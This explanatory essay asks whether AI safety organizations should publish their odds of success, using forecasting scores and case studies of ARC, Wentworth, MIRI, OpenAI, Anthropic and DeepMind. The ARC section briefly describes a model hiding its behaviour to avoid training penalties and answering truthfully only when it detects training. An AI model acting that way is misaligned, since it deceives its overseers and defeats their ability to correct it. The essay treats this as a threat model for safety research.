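# Should AI safety research organizations publish the odds that their own work will succeed?

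## What it means to state the odds of success

AI safety research organizations look for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Each pursues one or more research agendas, which are connected programmes of research that aim to solve a stated problem, and any agenda may fail. Donors often have to compare agendas with little information. If one organization calls its agenda "promising" and the head of another gives its agenda a 10% chance, as the head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has done, a donor cannot tell from these statements which agenda deserves the money. "Promising" could mean almost any probability, and the 10% could refer to several different events.

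People disagree widely about what probability words mean. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, asked more than 5,000 people to put numbers on common phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which is officially defined in the UK as 40–50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also tend to interpret the same word as a higher probability when the event would be more serious. Numbers can be imprecise too. More than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, so a stated 10% may only mean "around a tenth". Readers can still tell that it doesn't mean 60%, which they couldn't tell from a word like "promising".

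### Who does the research and who pays for it

Some safety organizations are nonprofits, such as Resolution, which brings together researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller research group. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Other researchers work in teams inside AI companies. Google DeepMind has separate teams for interpretability (explaining how a neural network produces its behaviour) and for automating alignment research, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Governments also run programmes, such as Safeguarded AI, which the British research funding agency ARIA pays for.

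Companies fund their own teams, while nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy, much of it from one source. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest funder, with about $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation follows with an expected $250 million and Longview Philanthropy with $200 million. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

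Organizations differ in how many donors they answer to. Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. Of that grant, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). AI companies also pay for some outside research. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that the AI Security Institute set up.

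What these funders usually receive from an applicant is a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the work should lead to the outcome the organization wants. The idea comes from programme evaluation. Civil servants who follow the UK government's *Magenta Book*, its guidance on evaluating policy, set out four stages:

- inputs, the money, people and activities that go in
- outputs, what the programme delivers
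- outcomes, its early and medium-term results
- impact, its long-term result

They also record the assumptions behind each step, the strength of the evidence for those assumptions, and the outside conditions success depends on. The guidance suggests adding a "negative programme theory", which lists reasons the steps might not happen.

Suppose an organization wants to build a deception detector, a tool that examines an AI model's internal workings to determine whether the model is misleading its users. The inputs are researchers and computing power, and the output is a working detector. The outcome is that leading AI companies run the detector on every new model and hold back the ones that fail. The impact is a lower takeover risk, meaning the probability that AI systems escape human control and seize power. Even if the organization described all this in detail and candidly listed the weak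 points, its donors would still not know how likely any of the steps were.

### Four different quantities

Asked for its odds of success, the organization could honestly give very different numbers, depending on what it took the question to mean.

A research organization could give the chance that it ever reaches its technical goal. Suppose this is 40%, because the problem is hard but the researchers think a few decades of work might well solve it. The organization could also give the chance that it reaches the goal in time, before AI systems become so powerful that the work would come too late. If three quarters of the possible successes come too late, this second figure is 10%.

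Neither number measures the benefit. Suppose takeover risk is 15% without a detector and 9% with one. A timely success then lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. It would lower the risk by 15 points if the detector solved the whole problem, and by close to zero if no company agreed to use it.

What remains is counterfactual impact, the difference the organization makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another group would have built an equally good detector in time in half of the cases where this organization does, only the other half counts. The expected fall in takeover risk that the organization can credit to itself is

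10% × ½ × 6 percentage points = 0.3 percentage points.

So "40%", "10%", "6 points" and "0.3 points" can all describe the same agenda without contradiction. The differences matter most when a donor compares agendas. The table compares the detector with a second hypothetical project, a better test for dangerous capabilities in AI models. The test is easier to build, and many other groups are also working on it.

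| | Deception detector | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal at all | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of reaching it in time | 10% | 80% |
| Fall in takeover risk after a timely success | 6 points | 0.5 points |
| Share of timely successes that others would have matched | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Counterfactual fall in takeover risk | 0.3 points | 0.05 points |

The capability test is eight times as likely to succeed in time, but the detector's expected benefit is six times as large. If the two cost the same, a donor who considered only the odds of success would fund the wrong one. The calculation leaves out side benefits, such as training researchers or showing that an approach is a dead end, which could change the ranking.

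Each of these quantities can change while the others stay the same. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* explains that the agency redirected £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. This left less time to finish the research, though the research itself had not become harder. ARIA also judged that timely international agreement on using the programme's planned safety checks had become less likely, which lowers the benefit of technical success even if the probability of that success stays the same. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people whom other new organizations also need. Some of what such an organization achieves would then displace work elsewhere, reducing its counterfactual impact.

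The odds also depend on how much work an organization counts as one agenda. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to work. With five independent bets that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five depended on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be little better than 10%. An organization that states its odds therefore has to specify the event, the deadline and whether the number covers one project or all of them.

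### Three audiences

An organization can work out its odds without publishing them, and it can tell some people and not others.

An organization's own staff have the most direct use for the odds, because they are deciding whether to spend years on the agenda and know enough about the work to challenge the estimate. A candid internal estimate can also help them decide when to stop.

A funder who hears the odds in confidence can compare them with those of other applicants, ask exactly what they refer to and review them when the grant comes up for renewal. Some funders make such forecasts themselves. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) describes how staff at Open Philanthropy included predictions in their internal write-ups of grants, such as 70% confidence that a grantee would reach a given milestone within a year. They used numbers partly because a colleague who writes that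 success "seems likely" might mean 55% or 90%. The write-ups were internal, but Open Philanthropy published statistics on the predictions' accuracy, so an organization can be open about its forecasting record without publishing every forecast.

The public includes small donors, job applicants, journalists, policymakers and rival organizations. Most of them cannot ask a follow-up question, and they may see the number in a headline without its definition. They are also the only check on an organization whose staff and main funder have both become too hopeful. A reason to tell a funder the odds may therefore not be a reason to publish them, and the danger of publishing them is no reason to keep them from the staff.

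### How to score a forecaster

People who hear the odds need a way to judge the forecaster. Good forecasters have two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, which Prieto and other writers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

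A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which projects are more likely to succeed. Suppose a funder is considering ten agendas, exactly one of which will succeed. An adviser who gives each agenda a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose among them.

The Brier score captures both skills in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

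Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. Suppose the detector organization makes five forecasts about its next year of work.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
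|---|---|---|---|
| Hire four researchers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Publish a first method | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Detect planted deception in a small model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Repeat the result in a large model | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Persuade an AI company to adopt the tool | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.56, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.112. More than half of the total comes from the one forecast on the wrong side of 50%. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. That score is a natural benchmark, but it is sometimes too easy to beat. If only one agenda in ten ever succeeds, someone who says 10% about every agenda will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual agendas. Brier scores are comparable only between people who forecast the same events, or events of similar difficulty.

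Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because forecasters under other systems could gain by stating something other than what they expected. (Brier's original scale ran from 0 to 2, so scores on it are double today's.) Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome removes that incentive. Someone who privately believes in a 10% chance and states 10% can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 30% raises the expected score to 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, which is worse. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that without the squaring, the score would reward extreme predictions, and the same person would do best by stating 0%. The incentive to be honest works only if someone scores the forecasts and the forecaster cares about the result. Stating 30% instead of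 10% worsens the expected score by 0.04, which may matter less to the forecaster than getting a grant.

Statisticians can also split a Brier score to see whether a forecaster lacks calibration or discrimination. In Kolassa's example, a forecaster makes 64 predictions and scores 0.199. Always stating the overall success rate would have scored 0.249. The forecaster's discrimination lowers that by 0.061, and poor calibration adds only 0.012. This forecaster's percentages are fairly trustworthy, but they separate successes from failures only modestly.

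Judging forecasts by their scores requires many forecasts, and an organization with one agenda will produce only one outcome. If its leader says 10% and the agenda fails, the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. A critic who had said 1% would score even better, at 0.0001, but the failure is very weak evidence for the critic's view, since it was 90% likely on the leader's view and 99% likely on the critic's. A success would be much stronger evidence for the leader's view, because it was ten times as likely on that view as on the critic's.

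Prieto's method for checking Open Philanthropy's calibration shows how slowly the evidence builds up. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then computes a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true rate. If a forecaster gives one event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the range for how often their "10%" events happen is about 3% to 78%. Ten such forecasts with one success narrow it to between 3% and 36%, and a hundred with ten successes to between 6% and 16%. No safety organization is going to finish a hundred agendas, so outsiders would have to judge its odds by looking at its smaller forecasts, like the five in the table, or by pooling the odds that many organizations have stated.

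There are three main positions on whether organizations should publish their odds. The first is that they should, so that donors, recruits and critics can compare agendas and hold the forecasters to their predictions. The second is that they should not, because the numbers are based on too little evidence and outsiders will misread them. The third is that they should instead publish milestones, which are intermediate results with a date and a test that outsiders can apply.

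## What safety organizations have said about their own chances

Few safety organizations have published a probability that their own work will succeed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has, and so has the researcher John Wentworth, who works with one colleague. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, has mostly described its chances in words. OpenAI and Anthropic have set target dates. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has explained its choice of research without saying how likely it is to succeed.

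### ARC's 10%

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026. In the announcement of his return, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The announcement also advertised jobs for researchers.

Christiano sees ARC as a backup plan in case existing safety methods fail. Most current safety research tries to influence what AI models learn from training, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect when they have gone wrong. He guessed there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. They could fail because developers train models by rewarding good behaviour and penalizing bad behaviour, and a capable model might learn to avoid the penalty by hiding what it does.

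ARC wants to understand the computation that produces a neural network's behaviour. Its researchers would first find a mechanistic explanation of why the network does well on its training data, then use it to predict how the network will behave in new situations. Finally, they would build those predictions into the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. Suppose a model answers truthfully only when it detects signs that it is being trained. Its answers in training would look perfect, but an explanation of why they are correct would show that they depend on those signs.

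The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, for example, a mathematician may be surprised, but people have almost always explained such results eventually. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to be right, even for a network with trillions of parameters.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He considers this bet much riskier, at "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and have explained them by hand. Neural networks acquire far more complicated behaviour through gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find explanations for this behaviour.

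Winning both bets would not guarantee success, because ARC would still have to finish the work in time. Christiano gave no exact figure for either bet, but as an illustration, if the first had a 90% chance and the second 45%, ARC would win both about 40% of the time. A 10% overall chance of success would then mean that ARC finishes in time in about a quarter of those cases.

In a footnote he defined what would count as achieving the most ambitious goals:

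- ARC can find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work on models trained on real-world data, where researchers must separate what a model has learned about the world from how its computation works.
- The explanations yield estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers that researchers could not practically get by running the model many times.

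The 10% is therefore the chance of reaching a technical goal in time. Christiano estimated the benefit separately. He expected success to cut takeover risk "by a lot", and he thought having ARC do the work now significantly raises the chance of success. After including smaller ways ARC might help, he concluded that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

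A fall in risk from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. Someone who took "a couple percent" to mean two percentage points would expect the risk to fall to 18%, a reduction five times as large.

Christiano did not say how he got from 10% to 0.4 points. If success removed the entire 20-point risk, and nobody else could have achieved the same, a 10% chance of success would be worth 10% × 20 = 2 points. His estimate is a fifth of that. The table shows three hypothetical ways to reach it.

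| Fall in takeover risk after success | Share of the successes due to ARC's work now | Expected fall from the main goal | Fall from smaller paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1/2 | 0.4 points | 0 | 0.4 points |
| 16 points | 1/4 | 0.4 points | 0 | 0.4 points |
| 6 points | 1/2 | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

A donor would want to know which row is closest to Christiano's view. In the second row, success nearly eliminates the risk but would probably happen even without ARC's current work, so a donor might prefer to wait before giving. In the first, success does half as much good but depends more on funding ARC now.

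Christiano argued that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as this one, some of the gambles would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. A 2% reduction may sound small for an organization's whole output over several years, but about 34 projects would halve the risk if each independently removed 2% of what remained.

Christiano also wrote that if the agenda fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He did not define "significant", so the year's results could be strong or weak evidence. If it means one in three, ARC has a 30% chance (90% × 1/3) of discovering its failure by mid-2027, and making no such discovery would raise the chance of eventual success from 10% to about 14% (0.1 ÷ 0.7). If it means two in three, the chance of an early discovery is 60%, and making none would raise the chance of success to 25%.

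Readers who questioned Christiano's numbers asked about the 20–30% rather than the 10%. One objected that current models already fail to do what people intend, so it made no sense to give existing methods a 70–80% chance of continuing to work. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. By that definition, a model can misbehave often even though the methods have not broken down. The reader accepted the clarification but still doubted that any method in use could work on much more capable systems.

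Christiano added that takeover was "fairly likely" even though existing methods might work in principle, because developers might apply them badly. Another reader asked how this fitted with his overall estimate of takeover risk, which he had described in a footnote to the announcement as similar to the 20–30%. Christiano answered that if existing methods break down, people could still avoid a takeover by developing new ones or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. For example, if the methods break down in a quarter of cases, and the chance of takeover is 40% in those cases and 13% in the rest, the total risk is about 20%. But "fairly likely" would then have to mean something like 10%, which few readers would have guessed.

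In a different objection, one reader argued that even a complete explanation of a model's computation might not reveal whether the model is aligned, because that depends on what people want and on the situation. If so, ARC could meet all three of its conditions and still reduce takeover risk by much less than the table assumes. Christiano conceded that ARC does not yet have a full account of how to connect its explanations to things in the outside world that lack a precise definition.

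The definition makes ARC's result easier to judge than the 10% alone would. An explanation that works only on small artificial networks would not count as success, however impressive. ARC still decides what quality of estimate it is aiming for, and people could disagree about when AI has made its researchers obsolete. ARC has also set smaller technical tests, which should produce evidence sooner.

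### Wentworth's better-than-even odds

Wentworth began with much higher odds for research that is also highly theoretical. In *The Plan* (2021), he proposed to clear up basic confusions about agency, such as how to tell whether a physical system has goals and what they are, and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI) kills everyone. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 10 to 15 years, which he described as a gut feeling.

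Much of his optimism depended on other people. He expected alignment researchers to agree within about five years on which questions to ask and which tools to use, and he expected progress to speed up after that.

A year later, Wentworth explained in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) that "better than 50/50" had included an allowance for unpleasant surprises. Based on his sense of the rate of progress, he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five to make the theory work in practice. He now thought seven years remained and was slightly more optimistic.

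Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 for finding natural abstractions, the concepts that many different minds would form about the same environment. He reported that this "basically didn't happen". An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, failed, although a related experiment on an image-generating network went well. He said he had spent much of the year on conferences, teaching and writing instead.

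The plan's odds depended heavily on when AGI would arrive. In the discussion of *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth gave a 20–30% chance of AGI arriving in around five years. If the plan could not succeed that quickly, it would have to succeed in more than two thirds of the other cases to have better-than-even odds overall. He did expect partial results to be useful if time ran short, so the required success rate was probably lower.

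The predicted event also changed slightly as other people repeated the number. A notice for The Bayesian Conspiracy's podcast episode *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) gave his odds that "we can align AI" in 10–15 years as better than 50/50. In the original estimate, he expected AGI in 10–15 years, and the plan had to work before it arrived. If AGI arrived after 5 years and a solution after 12, the plan would have failed by the original definition but succeeded by the notice's.

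The plan also changed. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth aimed first to understand abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internal concepts reliably. Researchers would then choose a suitable target among those concepts and direct the AI towards it. The target no longer had to be human values. Dropping that requirement could raise the chance of success by giving the plan more ways to work, but it also means that success does not refer to the same event in every yearly update.

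*The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) gave lower odds. Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its questions and tools. He had no firm probability for a good outcome, but said it was "definitely below 50% now". That figure covers good outcomes from anyone's work, so the chance that his own plan would produce one must also have been below 50%. He and his colleague had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory, which he called a major mistake because it neither worked well nor taught them much. They estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track.

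His reason for the change relates to a forecast he made in 2022. He gave a 40% chance that the field would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks, which he expected to give it a common framework. If his disappointment in 2024 means that this convergence did not happen, the forecast's squared error is 0.16, a little better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

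*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no odds. Wentworth described the work as "wide open, very exploratory" and said that he and his colleague were looking for the next foothold. One reader quoted the productivity estimate from 2024 and objected that progress looked too slow for people who had thought themselves that close. Another quoted his earlier forecasts about AGI and asked how they had changed. Because Wentworth had published numbers, these readers could ask about specific changes in his views. The numbers did not settle whether the theory was any good. Some critics judged the research itself, and thought he had studied a few very simple cases and was expecting too much from them.

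### MIRI's verbal judgements

MIRI has several times changed its mind about what success would require. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) recounts that the founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal reasoners should think and make decisions.

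People outside MIRI had the impression that it claimed a "medium" probability of success. When asked about this in 2016, Nate Soares, then its executive director, said the phrase probably came from an older debate about whether to ignore tiny probabilities. In that debate, "medium" meant anything large enough to matter for strategy, such as 1% or 10%. Soares did not think MIRI's odds of making the first AGI designs easy to align were "stellar", but he was comfortable saying they were higher than 1%.

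Soares had been more specific about research progress, naming five open problems in an earlier discussion and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. His colleague Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares counted this as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the problems. By that measure MIRI was well ahead of schedule. Yet its leaders later became far more pessimistic about alignment as a whole, so solving some of these problems was evidently far from solving alignment.

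In 2017 MIRI started a new research push, most of which it kept private. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for an AI that could be aligned, without relying on gradient descent and similar methods. At the end of 2019 MIRI said that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

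He was unsure why. MIRI might have carried out the research badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. MIRI stopped partly because the research seemed to be moving too slowly to finish before AGI, though some staff still hoped to rescue it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for approaches with "better odds" of solving alignment, but MIRI had not stated its odds for the old approach.

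Donors had little information for judging MIRI's research. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but outsiders could see only the research it chose to publish, which it called unrepresentative. If MIRI had published its odds of success beforehand as, say, 10%, donors would have known that failure was the expected result, but they still could not have told whether the theory was bad or MIRI had executed it badly. Separate estimates of whether the theory was sound and whether MIRI could develop it in time would have helped more, especially if MIRI had also described the results it expected by the end of 2019. To its credit, MIRI announced the failure on its own and held no formal fundraiser that winter because it preferred to wait until its plans were more solid.

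MIRI judged the whole field more harshly over the next few years, most famously in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI considered it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its main priorities, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

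MIRI thought its new policy work was also very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. This ranks the plans without showing how far apart their chances are. If policy had a 5% chance and research 4%, a donor who knew a good research team could reasonably have kept funding it. That would have been much harder to justify if research had only a 0.1% chance.

MIRI did use numbers for another uncertain question, when AGI would arrive. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers, and their median answer was 9 years. The mean was higher, at 14.6, partly because one researcher said 52. MIRI could also have polled them about success and published the spread of answers. Its staff did disagree. Lisa Thiergart, for example, argued in a footnote to the strategy update that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, where she thought it had a greater comparative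 advantage.

Some readers thought MIRI was too pessimistic. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Another worried that MIRI would lose its credibility on other AI risks if alignment research seemed to go well in the next few years. A third replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. It would be easier to decide how much less to trust MIRI if "very unlikely" had a number attached, since a breakthrough would count far more heavily against a stated 1% than against a stated 10%.

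### Target dates at OpenAI and Anthropic

MIRI's leaders also asked AI companies to explain how they expected to succeed, but not to give their odds of success. They praised OpenAI for publishing an alignment plan, although they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

In July 2023 OpenAI set its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed but that it was optimistic. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work. Solving the problem would include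 producing evidence that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. The four years end in July 2027, but with the team gone, nobody is responsible for meeting the deadline.

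A single probability would not have made this outcome much easier to interpret. Suppose the team had given itself a 30% chance of success if it kept its staff and computing power, and a 60% chance of keeping them. Its overall odds would have been 18%. When OpenAI dissolved the team, outsiders who had seen both estimates would have known that the team had lost its resources and that the 30% estimate remained untested. Someone who had seen only the 18% might have taken the team's end as evidence that automated alignment research does not work.

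In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.

The target and the forecast describe similar abilities, but their dates are at least three years apart. The 2027 standard may be easier to meet, or Anthropic may have chosen an ambitious date to make its researchers hurry. Amodei worried that very powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, which would be a reason to aim for an early date even if Anthropic was unlikely to meet it. If Anthropic had published the probability of meeting its 2027 target, readers would have known whether to be surprised by a miss. They would still need a test of whether Anthropic had met the target, because "most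 model problems" could mean most of the problems that researchers already know about or most of those that exist.

Anthropic's staff have been more explicit about their uncertainty. In 2023 the company described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and chose research that might help in each. Chris Olah, one of its founders, has used a scale of difficulty for alignment that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving the open mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible. People can spread their probability across the scale instead of choosing one point.

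A spread like this describes the problem. To turn it into a forecast of success, someone must also estimate how well the organization would do at each level. Here is a made-up example.

| Difficulty | Probability of this level | Chance of success at this level | Contribution to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Very hard | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

The total is 45.5%. More than two fifths of it comes from the easy case, where other groups would probably succeed too, so most of the organization's impact would come from the moderate case. The layout also helps people interpret a failure. If the organization failed, the probability that the problem was very hard would rise from 30% to about 52% (28.5 ÷ 54.5), and the probability that it was easy would fall from 20% to about 2%.

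### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a network's internal activity into simpler parts that each correspond to a recognizable concept. The team gave reasons for the change but did not state odds. It had tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, and a much simpler method had worked better.

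In December 2025 the team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and towards what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first, and measure their progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real goal.

Christiano considers ambitious interpretability very similar to ARC's agenda, but he thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to work. If ARC's chance is 10%, he must put ambitious interpretability well below that. He has also said that both are extremely hard and that he understands why people prefer something more pragmatic. He and Nanda's team could therefore agree about the odds and still choose differently, because Christiano thinks a small chance of a very large benefit is worth pursuing.

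Outsiders cannot tell whether they agree. If the team had given full reverse-engineering a 15% chance in 2023 and a 3% chance in 2025, its change of direction would be a warning to anyone funding similar work. If its estimate had stayed at 15% and it had simply found something more useful to do, another organization might have good reason to take over the research it left.

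## The case for publishing the odds

If Christiano and Nanda's team each published the odds they give to fully reverse-engineering neural networks, readers could see whether they disagree. Much of the case for publishing such odds comes from arguments about slightly different questions. Staff at a funder explained why they forecast the results of their own grants, MIRI asked AI companies to reveal their plans, and in autumn 2026 several writers disagreed about whether to prepare for a race to superintelligence or concentrate on stopping it.

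### What "promising" leaves out

Two researchers can sincerely call the same agenda promising when one gives it a 5% chance of success and the other gives it 60%, because how large a probability feels depends on what a person used to believe. In notes on his 2023 talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that a 10–20% risk of existential catastrophe from AI felt "pretty chill and low" to him because his estimate had once been much higher, though he also called it "objectively awful". Similarly, a researcher whose estimate for an agenda has risen from 1% to 10% might call it very promising, and a newcomer would not guess from those words that the estimate was 10%.

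Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser gave four reasons for putting numbers on grant forecasts in an internal document, which Prieto summarized in a footnote:

- There is some evidence that making and checking forecasts improves people's accuracy, which should eventually improve their grants.
- Numbers help the person who investigates a grant communicate with the person who decides on it.
- A written forecast lets the funder compare a grantee's results with what it expected at the time, which people easily forget.
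- The impact of a grant is often hard to measure, but a funder can still check whether the events it predicted happened about as often as it said they would.

Muehlhauser was writing for a funder, and not all of his reasons apply equally to the organizations that receive the money. Clear communication matters even more for them, since small donors usually can't ask what a word like "likely" means. His point about remembering expectations also applies, and a funder that has both its own forecast and the grantee's can discover a disagreement before making the grant.

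Impact is especially hard to measure in AI safety because, if no takeover happens, it may never be clear which project helped prevent it. Forecasts of smaller results would help with this more than the overall odds would, and they would give forecasters more practice.

An organization could get most of these benefits by forecasting in private, as Open Philanthropy's staff did, but publishing the forecasts also lets anyone score them. Prieto acknowledged that the people who made Open Philanthropy's predictions usually scored them too, and might unknowingly have chosen easy events or resolved ambiguous cases in their own favour.

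### Limiting what can later count as success

Research nearly always produces something. Suppose the organization building the deception detector announces a 40% chance that by the end of 2029 its tool will catch nine in ten planted deceptions in models it has never examined. By then it has published an influential paper and trained a dozen researchers, but the tool catches only half. The donors may have got good value, but the organization cannot present the paper as the success it was aiming for.

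The organization could get much of this benefit by publishing the date and the test without a probability. With the probability, donors also know how surprised to be if the work fails. This protects the organization too, since a donor who gave money after reading a stated 40% chance of success has little reason to treat failure as a broken promise.

Numbers also let readers see changes of mind, as Wentworth's did. Without them, an organization whose estimate fell from 40% to 15% could call its agenda promising both times.

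### A duty to publish a plan

MIRI's December 2022 challenge to AI companies shows how much accountability is possible without odds. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote it on behalf of Yudkowsky, with Soares's endorsement, after OpenAI had described its approach to alignment. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Bensinger asked each company to produce a plan and announce it as its current one, with branches allowed where the company expected to learn something important later.

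He argued that a written plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can find inconsistencies and notice when the company changes course. He also hoped that companies would compete to have the most reasonable plan. They could leave sensitive parts vague, for instance to avoid revealing how to make AI more capable.

A duty to publish a plan is easier to defend than a duty to publish the plan's odds of success. An AI company exposes other people to a risk, so they can reasonably ask how it intends to keep them safe, even if it has no settled view of its chances. A safety nonprofit usually doesn't create the risk. If it owes anyone its odds, it owes them mainly because it asks people for money and years of work in the hope that it will succeed.

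A plan also conveys little about how much its authors trust it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, describes a strategy for early AGI that gives top priority to safeguards for catching and correcting a misaligned model. The essay compares these safeguards to bumpers on a bowling lane, which turn a child's first throw from an almost certain miss into one that will almost certainly hit a few pins. The comparison explains the strategy well but doesn't show how likely the strategy is to succeed.

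When research must stay secret, its odds of success may be easier to publish than a plan. No one could learn how to build a more capable AI from a figure of 10%, so MIRI could have published odds even for the research it kept private.

### Dividing money and people between plans

Donors need odds most when choosing between different kinds of work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities: developing new AI capabilities safely, tracking the risks, and holding development back when safety requires it. Money spent on one can't be spent on the others. The choice became more pressing in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

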